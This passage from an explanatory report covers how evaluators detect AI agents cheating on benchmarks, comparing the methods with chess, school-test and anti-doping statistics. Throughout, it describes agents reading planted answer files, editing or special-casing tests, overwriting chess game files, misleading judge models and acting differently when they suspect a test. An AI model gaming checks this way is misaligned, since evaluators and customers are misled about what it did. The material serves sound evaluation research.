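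Other games have a bug in source code that the agent can read. In the Tower of Hanoi, the bug lets the agent place a larger disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, the agent can find its opponent's instructions, or a file whose contents the game adds to what the opponent sees.

Twelve models used a planted shortcut in an average of 17% of three-game series. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, 8.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest, 28.5%. Rates also differed widely between shortcuts. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited the bugs in 28% of series, and GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60%.

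The researchers also had agents play series of ten Wordle games, remembering the earlier games in each series. Once an agent had cheated, it almost always cheated again. This makes it less likely that the cheating was accidental, but ten games by one agent provide much less evidence than ten independent observations would.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies the method to 89 command-line tasks. It puts each task's reference solution and tests in a folder named "admin" and logs every read or write with a standard Linux tool. The table shows how often agents opened or changed these files under four sets of instructions.

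| Model | No extra instruction | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic condition, because an evaluator who knew the loophole would normally close it. The warning roughly halved the rate at which four of the models opened the files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often when warned.

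The log is strong evidence that an agent opened a file, but weaker evidence of why. A note in the folder only explains what the files are for, although the researchers describe it as indicating that agents should not explore the folder. An agent with no other instruction could reasonably think it was allowed to look, and a broad text search might open the files by accident. One run without a warning counts as reward hacking even though Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The rates in the two right-hand columns are easier to interpret because the agent had a clear instruction in those runs.

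A shortcut can also be in the data. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked agents to build models that predict a number or a category from a table. In one task, many rows come from the same source, which could be a customer. The value to predict is

y = β·x + b + noise

where x stands for the customer's recorded features, β for the weight of each feature, and b for a personal offset that the features do not reveal. The same customers appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can estimate b by averaging a customer's earlier values. The final hidden test has new customers, for whom the lookup is useless. A model that relies on it will therefore do much worse on the hidden test than on the public one.

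Two language models judged the runs of seven agents and classified 57.1% as reward hacking on average. In the prediction tasks with a numerical answer, the median error on the hidden data exceeded the public error by 1.005 in the runs classified as reward hacking and by 0.012 in the others. The judges saw the hidden scores, so this difference does not independently confirm their classifications.

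Under their instructions, the judges also had to count any run that showed the expected gap, even if its code was clean. That would include honest overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its data that do not hold elsewhere. Averaging by customer is a common technique, and the sample log in the agents' instructions lists "try target mean by group" as an experiment. The gap is therefore good evidence of an inflated score but not always of cheating. However, the agents in half the runs had an explicit rule against such shortcuts, and the rate was still 54%.

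### Tests the agent never sees

Hidden tests work similarly for programming. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard contest problems and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. An agent that writes the expected answers into its program should pass the tests it can see and fail the hidden ones.

Three commercial coding agents produced 14 solutions that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. On review, seven were reward hacking. Another three used a rule of thumb that did not solve the general problem, and the other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Each of those four failed only one hidden test, so requiring two failures would have cleared them, though it might also have cleared some cheats.

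The hidden tests also missed three of Claude Code's rule-of-thumb solutions, which passed every test because the hidden tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. Some agents hard-coded the answers to only a few tests and failed other visible ones, so an evaluator who examined only successful runs would have missed these attempts.

A language model that read the problem and the final program did better than hidden tests. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cheating. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added little to such a judge. But the evaluation included only 12 examples of cheating, and not all of the runs that every method cleared were reviewed. Contest programs are also short enough for a judge to read in full. Hidden tests remain cheaper to run, and misleading comments in the code cannot influence them.

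### Tasks with no honest solution

If an honest agent cannot pass a test, the baseline pass rate is zero. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one version, they changed a single expected answer, so that a function that should return 2 had to return 3 to pass. In the other, they added a second test that required a different answer from the first. They told the agents to follow the written instructions and, if the tests were wrong, to stop and say so. In principle, a single pass then proves cheating without a z-score.

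GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered answer from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, but only 2.9% of those from programming contests. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote a program that counted its calls from the test and returned a different answer the second time, or an object that tested as equal to anything.

A pass proves cheating only if the task is really impossible, so this has to be checked. Zhong and colleagues ran the original repair and an empty repair against each altered SWE-bench task, and discarded 8.8% of the single-change tasks and 3.4% of the contradictory ones because one of these repairs passed. They could not do this for the contest problems, which had no standard solutions. Even a confirmed violation may be fairly innocent. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the agents broke the instructions by correcting a faulty test, which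 a programmer might welcome.

Successful runs on these tasks are known to be cheating, so they are useful for testing judges. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of the cheats on contest problems. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one case, an agent cited compatibility with older versions to justify code that contradicted the task, and Opus 4 accepted the excuse. These results are probably better evidence that records can mislead a judge than *BenchShield*'s 36%, because the labels are much harder to dispute.

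Newer models still cheat on ImpossibleBench. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and each cheated on 78–100% of the tasks it attempted. The same models cheated at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie, where an honest solution usually exists.

A test can use a task that is nearly impossible rather than strictly impossible, such as beating a strong chess engine. In an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, language models played Black against the chess engine Stockfish and entered their moves through a command line. Fortune (2025) reports that many of them cheated, either by asking Stockfish for moves or by overwriting the game's files. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 cheated readily, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only when prompted.

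The Elo system gives a rough idea of how surprising an honest win would be. A player rated d points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

Even a grandmaster rated 2500 would expect to score only about one point in 400 games against Stockfish 16, which is rated 3544. A win by a language model would therefore be very strong evidence of cheating. But game results would not reveal all cheating, because an agent that copied Stockfish's moves would be playing an equal opponent and might well draw or lose.

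### Repeating the run with the loophole closed

Evaluators can also test an existing benchmark without planting anything. If they suspect a particular loophole, they can run the agent once with the loophole open and once with it closed, keeping everything else the same, and compare the success rates.

Suppose an agent passes 90 of 100 runs with the loophole open and 40 of 100 with it closed. The difference is 50 percentage points. If the runs are independent, its standard error is

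√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) = 0.057

and the 95% interval is 0.50 ± 1.96 × 0.057, or about 39 to 61 points. Luck is not a serious explanation for a difference of this size. If closing the loophole changed nothing else, about 50 of the agent's 90 passes depended on it.

This is much weaker evidence about any single pass. The agent may have cheated in about 50 runs and solved the other 40 honestly, or it may have cheated in all 90, including 40 it could have solved without help. The two success rates would be the same in either case, so the chance that a randomly chosen pass involved cheating could be anywhere from about 56% to 100%. An evaluator who wants to know which runs involved cheating still has to examine them. For someone who only wants to know how capable the agent is, the 40% is the more useful number.

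A success rate that stays the same after a loophole is closed does not show that the agent was honest either. In Thaman's log-file task, the agent that had copied the answers solved the task properly after the answer file was removed. Closing the loopholes across that benchmark removed most of the cheating but barely changed the success rate, because the agents had often taken shortcuts on tasks they could do.

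Detecting small effects also requires many runs. For an agent that succeeds about half the time, 100 runs on each side give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the difference. If the observed drop were 6 points, the confidence interval would exclude zero only with more than 500 runs on each side. Repeated attempts at the same few tasks would provide less information than these calculations assume, because an agent tends to keep passing or failing the same task.

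The hardest part may be closing the loophole without making the honest task harder. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but performance on the original, solvable tasks also fell. Agents normally use tests to find their own mistakes. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored honest performance, although it did not prevent every form of cheating. Evaluators could check for this problem by running an agent that does not use the loophole, once with the loophole open and once with it closed. If its score falls when the loophole is closed, the change has made the honest task harder.

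Moving the checker to a separate environment is often a cleaner solution. In *BenchShield*'s collection, this would have removed 82–95% of the tasks' exposure to four kinds of weakness, including hidden files the agent could read and scores it could forge. It would not have helped with a checker that treats a crash as a pass, or one that accepts work that does not serve the task's purpose.

### What a built test can miss

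Planted traps catch only the cheating that their designers anticipated. An agent that ignores the "admin" folder and finds another weakness in the task will appear honest in the log. An agent's result on one trap is also a poor guide to its result on another. Of the four models tested on both the planted files and ImpossibleBench, GLM-5.2 opened the files most often but cheated least on the benchmark. Several different traps are better than one, but a low rate on all of them would still not rule out cheating in some new way.

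The timing of the cheating also suggests that a trap may not be representative of other opportunities to cheat. In the command-line tasks with a general warning, half of the agents that opened the planted files did so in the first quarter of the run. In *BenchShield*'s collection, the typical first attempt came 60% of the way through, after much legitimate work. A folder of answers tests whether an agent will take an easy opportunity, but agents find many real loopholes only after they get stuck and start looking for them.

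Agents may also recognise that they are being tested. A folder of solutions beside a difficult task is suspicious, and a warning about unintended solutions makes it more so. In one run with the general warning, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote at the start that it would avoid leaked labels and quirks of the environment. It might have behaved that way without the warning, or it might have inferred from the warning what the evaluator was looking for. If agents behave better when they suspect a test, the measured rates of cheating will be too low.

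If an agent notices the trap, this matters less when the purpose is to measure capability, because an agent that then works honestly gets a score that reflects its ability. But that score cannot show how the agent would behave when it believes nobody is checking. Hidden tests have an advantage here because the agent has nothing unusual to notice.

None of these designs covers ordinary use, which is their most serious limitation. A customer who asks an agent to repair a program usually has no reference solution or hidden tests, is unlikely to pay for 100 repetitions with a loophole closed, and often does not know that a loophole exists.

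Some of the precautions carry over. A company can make its tests read-only, keep a few of them private, and let the agent report that it can't complete a task. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though the option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. These measures can reduce cheating, but the customer can't use them to determine whether the agent cheated on a particular piece of work.

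## Whether honest performance can be predicted, and what a sudden jump shows

An unusual result is evidence of cheating only if someone can predict what an honest result would have been. The four views depend on that prediction to different degrees. FIDE's presumption requires a precise prediction, while someone who uses a statistic only to support other evidence can use a rougher one. An evaluator who finds a copied answer key in the action record hardly needs a prediction at all. If a test has no honest solution, the evaluator already knows that an honest agent would fail it.

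In chess, ratings and archives of past games make it possible to predict a player's honest performance, and the prediction usually stays accurate because most adults improve slowly. An AI agent has no comparable history. Its developer may replace it within months, and the new model may be far stronger. In one respect, though, an agent is easier to study than a chess player, because an evaluator can run it on the same task hundreds of times.

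### Large jumps that were honest

The performance of earlier models, the obvious substitute for a rating, can be a very poor guide to how a new model will perform. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, launched it on 25 March 2026. The best frontier model tested at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May, gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

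Anyone extrapolating from these results would have expected the next model to score about 1% too. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. *ARC Prize 2026* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November (Faisal, 2026).

This jump is extreme by chess standards. If we treat the scores as results against a fixed opponent, the Elo formula puts GPT-5.5 about 946 points below that opponent and GPT-6 Astra about 90 points above it. OpenAI's models would have gained more than 1,000 points in four months, roughly the distance from a 1400 club player to an international master. The conversion gives only a rough sense of scale, because ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how many actions an agent needs.

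The Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real paid freelance projects, shows a similar rise. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent did work at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

There is good reason to think the gain on ARC-AGI-3 was real. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model kept compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted, and which actions to take and in what order. In a separate setup that let the model write and run its own code, ARC Prize saw no sign that it tried to break out of its sandbox. But this evidence comes from the model's notes and actions. The score of 62.7% alone could not show whether the model had somehow obtained the solutions.

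Human performance would also have been a misleading baseline here. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A detector that used the human median as the limit of honest play would have flagged the model on almost every level.

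FIDE's rule on unfounded complaints therefore seems even more appropriate for AI agents than for chess players. Under the rule, a complaint is manifestly unfounded if it rests only on stronger play than the player's rating suggests. But it is not manifestly unfounded if the evidence would lead a reasonable person to believe that cheating could have occurred, although an investigation must still establish whether it did. For an agent, that evidence could be a suspicious command or an improbable pattern of right and wrong answers.

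A low baseline can also be misleading. Chess players sometimes play badly on purpose to lower their rating before a later event, which FIDE treats as a form of cheating called sandbagging. Their normal games then look far too good for their rating. An agent's baseline can be too low without any deception. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on a setup that discarded its reasoning after each action, so part of the later rise may come from models that perform better under that restriction.

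### False gains that looked like ordinary progress

A false gain can look normal. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which a model repairs a real open-source Python program, and a repair counts only if it passes tests the model cannot see. Over six months, the best score rose slowly from 74.9% to 80.9%, a trend that would not have raised suspicion.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem description, for some of the tasks. This is contamination, meaning that test material was in the models' training data. The tasks come from public code repositories, which many AI developers train on. A model that recalls a repair breaks no rule during the run, but its score overstates what it can do on a new problem.

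OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models. Experienced engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 59.4% had defects that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, such as tests that required a function name the task description never mentioned. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required an "edit_only" parameter, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the detail that this parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework it was repairing.

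The model's successes on particular tasks made no sense unless it remembered the answers, but its total score of 80.9% was possible without any memory of them. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are defective, and a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the correct repair, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of it. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to reproduce details of the description and the repair, including the line numbers. This is convincing evidence that the models remembered some tasks. It doesn't show how much memory raised their scores, and a model that can recall a repair under questioning may not use it in a normal attempt.

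### What fresh problems can separate

A model that has learned to program should do about as well on new problems as on old ones of equal difficulty, while a model that has memorised answers should do worse on the new ones. Evaluators can test for memorisation by writing new problems after a model's training has ended or by keeping a set of problems private, but it is difficult to make these problems as hard as the old ones without making them harder.

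Suppose a model scores 80% on a public benchmark and 60% on a fresh set of problems. An older model, trained before the benchmark came out, scores 50% on the public set and 45% on the fresh one. The older model cannot have memorised either set, so the fresh problems are probably harder by around 5 percentage points. Memorisation is then a plausible explanation for the other 15 points of the newer model's 20-point drop. Without the older model, an evaluator might have attributed the whole drop to memorisation.

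Rewording the original problems keeps their difficulty more nearly constant. If an evaluator changes the numbers in a maths question, the method stays the same but the memorised answer becomes wrong. Rewording works less well for software repairs, because a model that has memorised the idea behind a repair can still use it when all the variables have new names.

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning procedure found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. But OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If a model scores lower on SWE-bench Pro, it may be getting less help from memory, or the tests may be rejecting correct work, and comparing the two total scores can't show which explanation is right.

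### Looking inside the score

Schools have the same difficulty with sudden gains, because an excellent teacher and a dishonest one can both raise a class's scores. In *Rotten Apples*, a 2003 study of Chicago's public schools, the economists Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who had given pupils the answers or altered their answer sheets. They had each pupil's answer to each question on a multiple-choice test given between 1993 and 2000, from more than 40,000 classes.

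They looked first for gains that did not last. What pupils learn from a good teacher should still help them the following year, at least in part, but a correction on an answer sheet will not. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class from 0 to 1 by how much its pupils' scores had risen that year, and again by how much the same pupils' scores rose the next year. They combined the two ranks as

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

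A class that ranked 0.98 in the first year and 0.05 in the second would score 0.96 + 0.90 = 1.86, close to the maximum of 2. A class that ranked 0.98 and then 0.60 would score 1.12, because its pupils kept improving.

The second kind of evidence came from the answers themselves. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, given the pupil's background and their earlier and later test scores. This resembles Regan's prediction of chess moves. They then measured four things:

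- how unlikely the most surprising block of identical answers in the class was
- how closely the pupils' answers agreed over the whole test
- whether that agreement was concentrated in a few questions
- whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right, compared with others who had the same total score

In most classes, how suspicious the answers looked had little to do with whether the class made a large gain that vanished the next year. But the rate of such gains rose sharply among classes with very suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt used the excess over the ordinary rate to estimate how many classes had cheated. Suppose 500 of 10,000 classes have answers in the most suspicious 5%. If 5% of ordinary classes have a large gain that later vanishes, we would expect about 25 such classes among the 500. If there are 135, the excess is 110, so about 1.1% of all classes probably cheated.

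Depending on the threshold, the real data gave estimates of cheating in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on a single subject test, and in 3.4% to 5.6% on at least one of the four tests taken each year. The method assumes that, without cheating, the two signs would be as weakly related in the most suspicious classes as in ordinary ones. Jacob and Levitt could not observe this directly, but they found no sign of cheating when they randomly reassigned pupils to imaginary classes.

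They also simulated a good teacher by changing wrong answers to right ones, mainly on the easier questions that pupils had been missing, and letting some of the gain last into the next year. When this teacher raised the scores of half the class by six questions, the method flagged the class as cheating only 2% of the time. It caught a crude cheat, who produced the same gain by filling in six consecutive answers, in more than half of the cases. The gains were the same size, so the difference in detection came from the pattern of answers and how long the gain lasted. The method missed most smaller changes, and when the cheat altered three answers for a quarter of the class, it detected the cheating 4% of the time.

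### The supervised retest

In spring 2002 the school district let Jacob and Levitt test their method on new cases, and it retested 117 classes three to four weeks after the original exam (Jacob and Levitt 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). Specially trained staff supervised the retest, kept the answer sheets under guard and used a different version of the exam. The following year's scores did not exist yet, so Jacob and Levitt chose most of the classes from the 2002 gains and answer patterns alone.

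The results for reading are in points on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 a year:

| Type of class | Gain on the original exam | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

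Pupils knew that the retest did not count, so some may have tried less hard. Lower effort cannot explain much of the fall in the suspicious classes' scores, because the other classes took the retest under the same conditions and their scores fell little or not at all.

In maths, classes with suspicious answers had gained 30.0 points and those with normal answers had gained 28.8, so the size of the gain could hardly have distinguished the two groups. On the retest, the suspicious classes lost 10.7 points and the others lost 3.3.

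The classes in the second row of the table had not improved unusually. Jacob and Levitt thought that weak teachers might have cheated to hide how little their pupils had learned, and the retest supports this. A search for sudden jumps would have missed these classes. It could also miss an agent that cheats just enough to match its predecessor.

Not every suspicious class had cheated on every part of the exam, and a drop in scores on the retest does not show who changed the answers. The district further investigated 29 classes whose scores had fallen by more than a year's worth of progress, partly by studying erasures on the answer sheets.

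Jacob and Levitt also used the retest to compare their four measures of suspicious answers. Missing easy questions while getting hard ones right was by far the best predictor of a fall in scores. Classes in the top 1% on this measure lost about 10 more points than otherwise similar classes. Identical blocks of answers predicted a fall of only about 3 points, although they look far more suspicious. The sample had an unusually large number of suspected cheats, so the exact weights might not suit ordinary classes.

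### Two agents that both score 60%

We can apply the same measure to an AI agent. Suppose a test has 12 easy tasks and 8 hard ones, and an honest agent of a certain ability passes each easy task with probability 0.90 and each hard one with probability 0.15. On average, it should pass 12 of the 20 tasks, or 60%.

Agent A passes all the easy tasks and fails all the hard ones. Agent B's failures look random, and it passes 7 easy tasks and 5 hard ones. Both score exactly 60%. An alternative explanation is that an agent has a leaked answer key covering about 60% of the tasks, without regard to difficulty, and cannot solve the rest. It would then pass each task with probability 0.60. If the tasks are independent, we can multiply the probabilities to find how likely each exact pattern is:

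| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 0.90¹² × 0.85⁸ = 0.077 | 0.90⁷ × 0.10⁵ × 0.15⁵ × 0.85³ = 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Partial answer key | 0.60¹² × 0.40⁸ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.60¹² × 0.40⁸ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

Agent A's pattern is about 54,000 times more likely if the agent is honest than if it has the answer key, while Agent B's is about 6,400 times more likely if it has the answer key. These ratios are strong evidence, even though the two runs had identical scores. The odds that either agent cheated also depend on the base rate of cheating.

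The strength of the evidence depends heavily on knowing which tasks are hard for an honest agent. If the true probabilities were 0.70 for the easy tasks and 0.45 for the hard ones, the expected score would still be 60%, but Agent B's pattern would be only 2.3 times more likely with the answer key. An evaluator who wrongly assumed 0.90 and 0.15 would have accused the agent on very weak evidence.

What people find hard is often easy for an AI agent, and the reverse, so human judgments of difficulty may not predict which tasks an honest agent will pass. Chicago's pupils could be compared with thousands of others who took the same test. The best equivalent for an agent is probably the record of similar models on the same tasks, but that may also mislead if a new model has learned a skill the older ones lacked. The method also fails on an agent with a complete answer key, because an agent that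 passes everything leaves no pattern of failures to examine.

### Comparing an agent with others or with itself

Regan's test compares a player with others of the same rating, so it uses a population baseline. Anti-doping authorities have moved further towards an individual baseline. The Athlete Biological Passport, which Watkins compared to Regan's test in the Tetimov case, tracks measurements such as the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. For a new athlete, the expected range comes mainly from other athletes. As results accumulate, the athlete's own history counts for more.

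A simplified calculation shows the advantage. Suppose athletes' normal haemoglobin levels average 150 grams per litre, with a standard deviation of 9 between athletes. A single athlete's readings also vary from test to test, with a standard deviation of 5. For an athlete with n earlier readings that average x, the best forecast of the next one is

forecast = (150/9² + n·x/5²) ÷ (1/9² + n/5²)

If an athlete's five earlier readings average 145, the forecast for the next reading is 145.3. Its standard deviation is 5.45, which includes the remaining uncertainty about the athlete's normal level. A next reading of 165 would be 3.6 standard deviations above the forecast. Compared with the whole population, where single readings have a standard deviation of 10.3, the same reading would be only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and would attract no attention.

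The individual baseline can also clear someone. An athlete who usually has readings around 168 and now has one of 170 is 1.9 standard deviations above the population mean, but only 0.6 above their own forecast. The baseline's main weakness is that if an athlete was already doping when the tests began, the forecast will include the effect.

For an AI agent, the equivalent would be its own earlier runs on the same tasks. This should work better in one respect than it does for athletes and chess players, who can improve through training or study. A model with fixed parameters does not improve between two runs unless it keeps notes or other memory from the first, so if the model, tasks and setup are the same, a clear change in its success rate cannot come from learning.

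Suppose an agent has failed a task in all of 50 independent runs. Its true success rate is then probably below 6%. At a rate of 6%, the chance of passing the next five runs would be less than one in a million. If the agent does pass all five, something has almost certainly changed, perhaps because an answer file has appeared in the test environment or someone has given the agent internet access. The evaluator still has to find the cause, since fixing a bug in the checker would produce the same jump. The original 50 runs can serve as an honest baseline only if the agent didn't cheat in them.

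### Why the comparison breaks so easily

A new version of a model is in effect a new player, even when its name differs only by a decimal. Developers also change the software around a model, and this can matter as much as a change of model. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same games at six levels of reasoning effort, with two setups. The standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, a provider adapter, preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations:

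| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, the adapter raised the score by 80 percentage points without any change to the model. On the standard setup, the model did worse with low effort than with none, so an evaluator could not assume that a larger reasoning budget always helps. Other developers' models are also sensitive to the setup. According to Faisal, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard setup and 97.5% with an adapter.

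Baselines for resource use are just as fragile. On the games that GPT-6 Astra solved with both setups at the same level of effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. An evaluator who had recorded its token use on the standard setup might have taken this drop for a shortcut. Cost did not always rise with effort either. On the standard setup, the run at maximum effort cost about $26,000, while the run with no reasoning effort cost about $50,000.

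Benchmark scores can change with the software used to run the test, even when the tasks stay the same. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that in February 2026 it significantly upgraded the software it uses to run models on the benchmark. A rise in scores between January and March could therefore come from a better model, better software or both.

Evaluators can separate these causes by running the old and new versions of a model on both the old and new setups. If the old version also improves on the new setup, the software probably explains part of the rise. This requires the developer to keep the old version available, and it can be expensive. One run of GPT-6 Astra through ARC-AGI-3 cost about $17,000 to $50,000, depending on the settings. Twenty runs at maximum effort on the standard setup would cost more than $500,000 and give only a rough idea of how much the model's score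 normally varies.

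## How many honest runs would be flagged

However good a baseline is, some honest results will differ from it enough to be flagged. How far a flag can be trusted depends on how the number of these false alarms compares with the number of cheats the test catches. Regan explains this to chess arbiters by comparing tests for two illnesses. Suppose 10,000 people take a test that is 99.9% accurate, for a cancer that one person in 10,000 has. The test should identify the one patient and wrongly flag about ten healthy people, so a person who tests positive has only about one chance in eleven of having the cancer. If the test is instead for Covid, at a time when 1% of people have it, there will be about 100 true positives and ten false ones, so a positive result is right about ten times in eleven.

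Regan estimates that only about one player in 10,000 cheats in in-person chess. The rate in online chess is closer to one in 50.

### The same z-score in person and online

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The test flags a share b × d of all performances correctly and a share (1 − b) × f wrongly. The chance that a flagged performance involved cheating is therefore

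b·d ÷ (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

This is Bayes' rule. It is often easier to use as odds:

odds of cheating = b/(1 − b) × d/f

The first factor depends only on how common cheating is, and the second depends only on the test. An honest player reaches a z-score of 4 about once in 31,574 performances, so f is about 1/31,574. The detection rate is harder to know, so the table shows results for three values.

| Share of cheats who reach z = 4 | Chance of cheating, in person (1 in 10,000) | Chance of cheating, online (1 in 50) |
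|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 61% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 24% | 98.5% |

For games played in person, a score of 4 leaves the probability of cheating well below the 99% that Regan associates with comfortable satisfaction, even if every cheat scores at least 4. Online, a score of 4 is enough to reach 99% unless the test misses most cheats.

Regan disputes the bottom row in his 2022 talk. He argues that if the test catches only a tenth of cheats, the chance that an honest player scores 4 generally also falls to a tenth of what it was, so the online odds stay at about 600 to 1. This looks like a mistake, because the z-scale already fixes how often honest players reach 4, however many cheats the test misses. The odds should fall to about 64 to 1.

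Honest players reach FIDE's online threshold of 4.25 about once in 94,000 performances, so a player flagged there is still 99.5% likely to have cheated even if only a tenth of cheats score that high. The in-person threshold of 5.00 leaves a smaller margin. If every cheat reached it, the odds that a flagged player had cheated would be about 350 to 1, but they drop below 99 to 1 if fewer than about 28% of cheats reach it. Nobody has measured that share, and a player who takes help on only a few moves will not come close to 5.00.

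### A hundred thousand performances a year

If all of the nearly 100,000 performances in FIDE's prize events each year were honest, about 135 would have z-scores above 3 and about three would have scores above 4. The chance of a year without any score above 4 would be only about 4%. A 4.1 found by searching a year's results for the most extreme performance is therefore probably just luck. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect.

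Bayes' rule already accounts for the number of players searched if the base rate covers all of them. At a base rate of one in 10,000, there would be ten cheats among the 100,000 performances. If all ten scored above 4, along with about three honest players, the chance that each of the thirteen had cheated would again be 76%. Dividing the odds by the number of players would count that number twice.

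Testing one player repeatedly raises the chance of a false flag. Suppose an arbiter recalculates a player's score after each of nine rounds and flags any result that honest play produces 1% of the time. If the nine results were independent, an honest player would be flagged at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%. Each total includes the earlier games, so the actual probability is lower, roughly 4%, but still four times what the arbiter intended.

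Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, propose a test that an arbiter can check after every game. It keeps a running total that starts at 1. Each new game multiplies the total by a number that is large if the game looks assisted and averages no more than 1 if the player is honest. A theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that an honest player's total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the arbiter looks. This solves the problem of repeated testing, but the guarantee still depends on having the right baseline model of honest play.

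Checking for more kinds of suspicious behaviour also increases the number of comparisons. Regan discusses a player who wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather and had a z-score of 3.29, which honest players reach about once in 2,000 performances. If ten players a year wear heavy sweaters in hot weather, an honest one should also reach that score about once in 200 years. But if officials look for ten equally rare oddities, an honest player should show one of them and reach that score about once in 20 years. Similarly, an evaluator who checks for many suspicious commands can expect to find more honest runs that combine one with a high score.

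### Nakamura's winning streak

In November 2023 Kramnik drew attention to a run of three-minute games on Chess.com in which Hikaru Nakamura, a five-time US champion, had scored 45.5 points out of 46. Chess.com's *Professor Finds Nakamura’s Winning Streaks Statistically Normal, Kramnik Dismisses It* quotes him as writing, "I believe that everyone would find this interesting." He did not explicitly accuse Nakamura of cheating.

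Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, describe Kramnik's reasoning as the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of the evidence if someone is innocent with the chance that they are innocent given the evidence. They also show that the streak was less surprising than it looks. Nakamura was rated about 3300 and his opponents averaged 2933. The Elo formula gives him an expected score of 0.892 per game, and Maharaj and colleagues treat this as his chance of winning. The probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is then

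46 × 0.8916⁴⁵ × 0.1084 ≈ 0.0286

or about one in 35.

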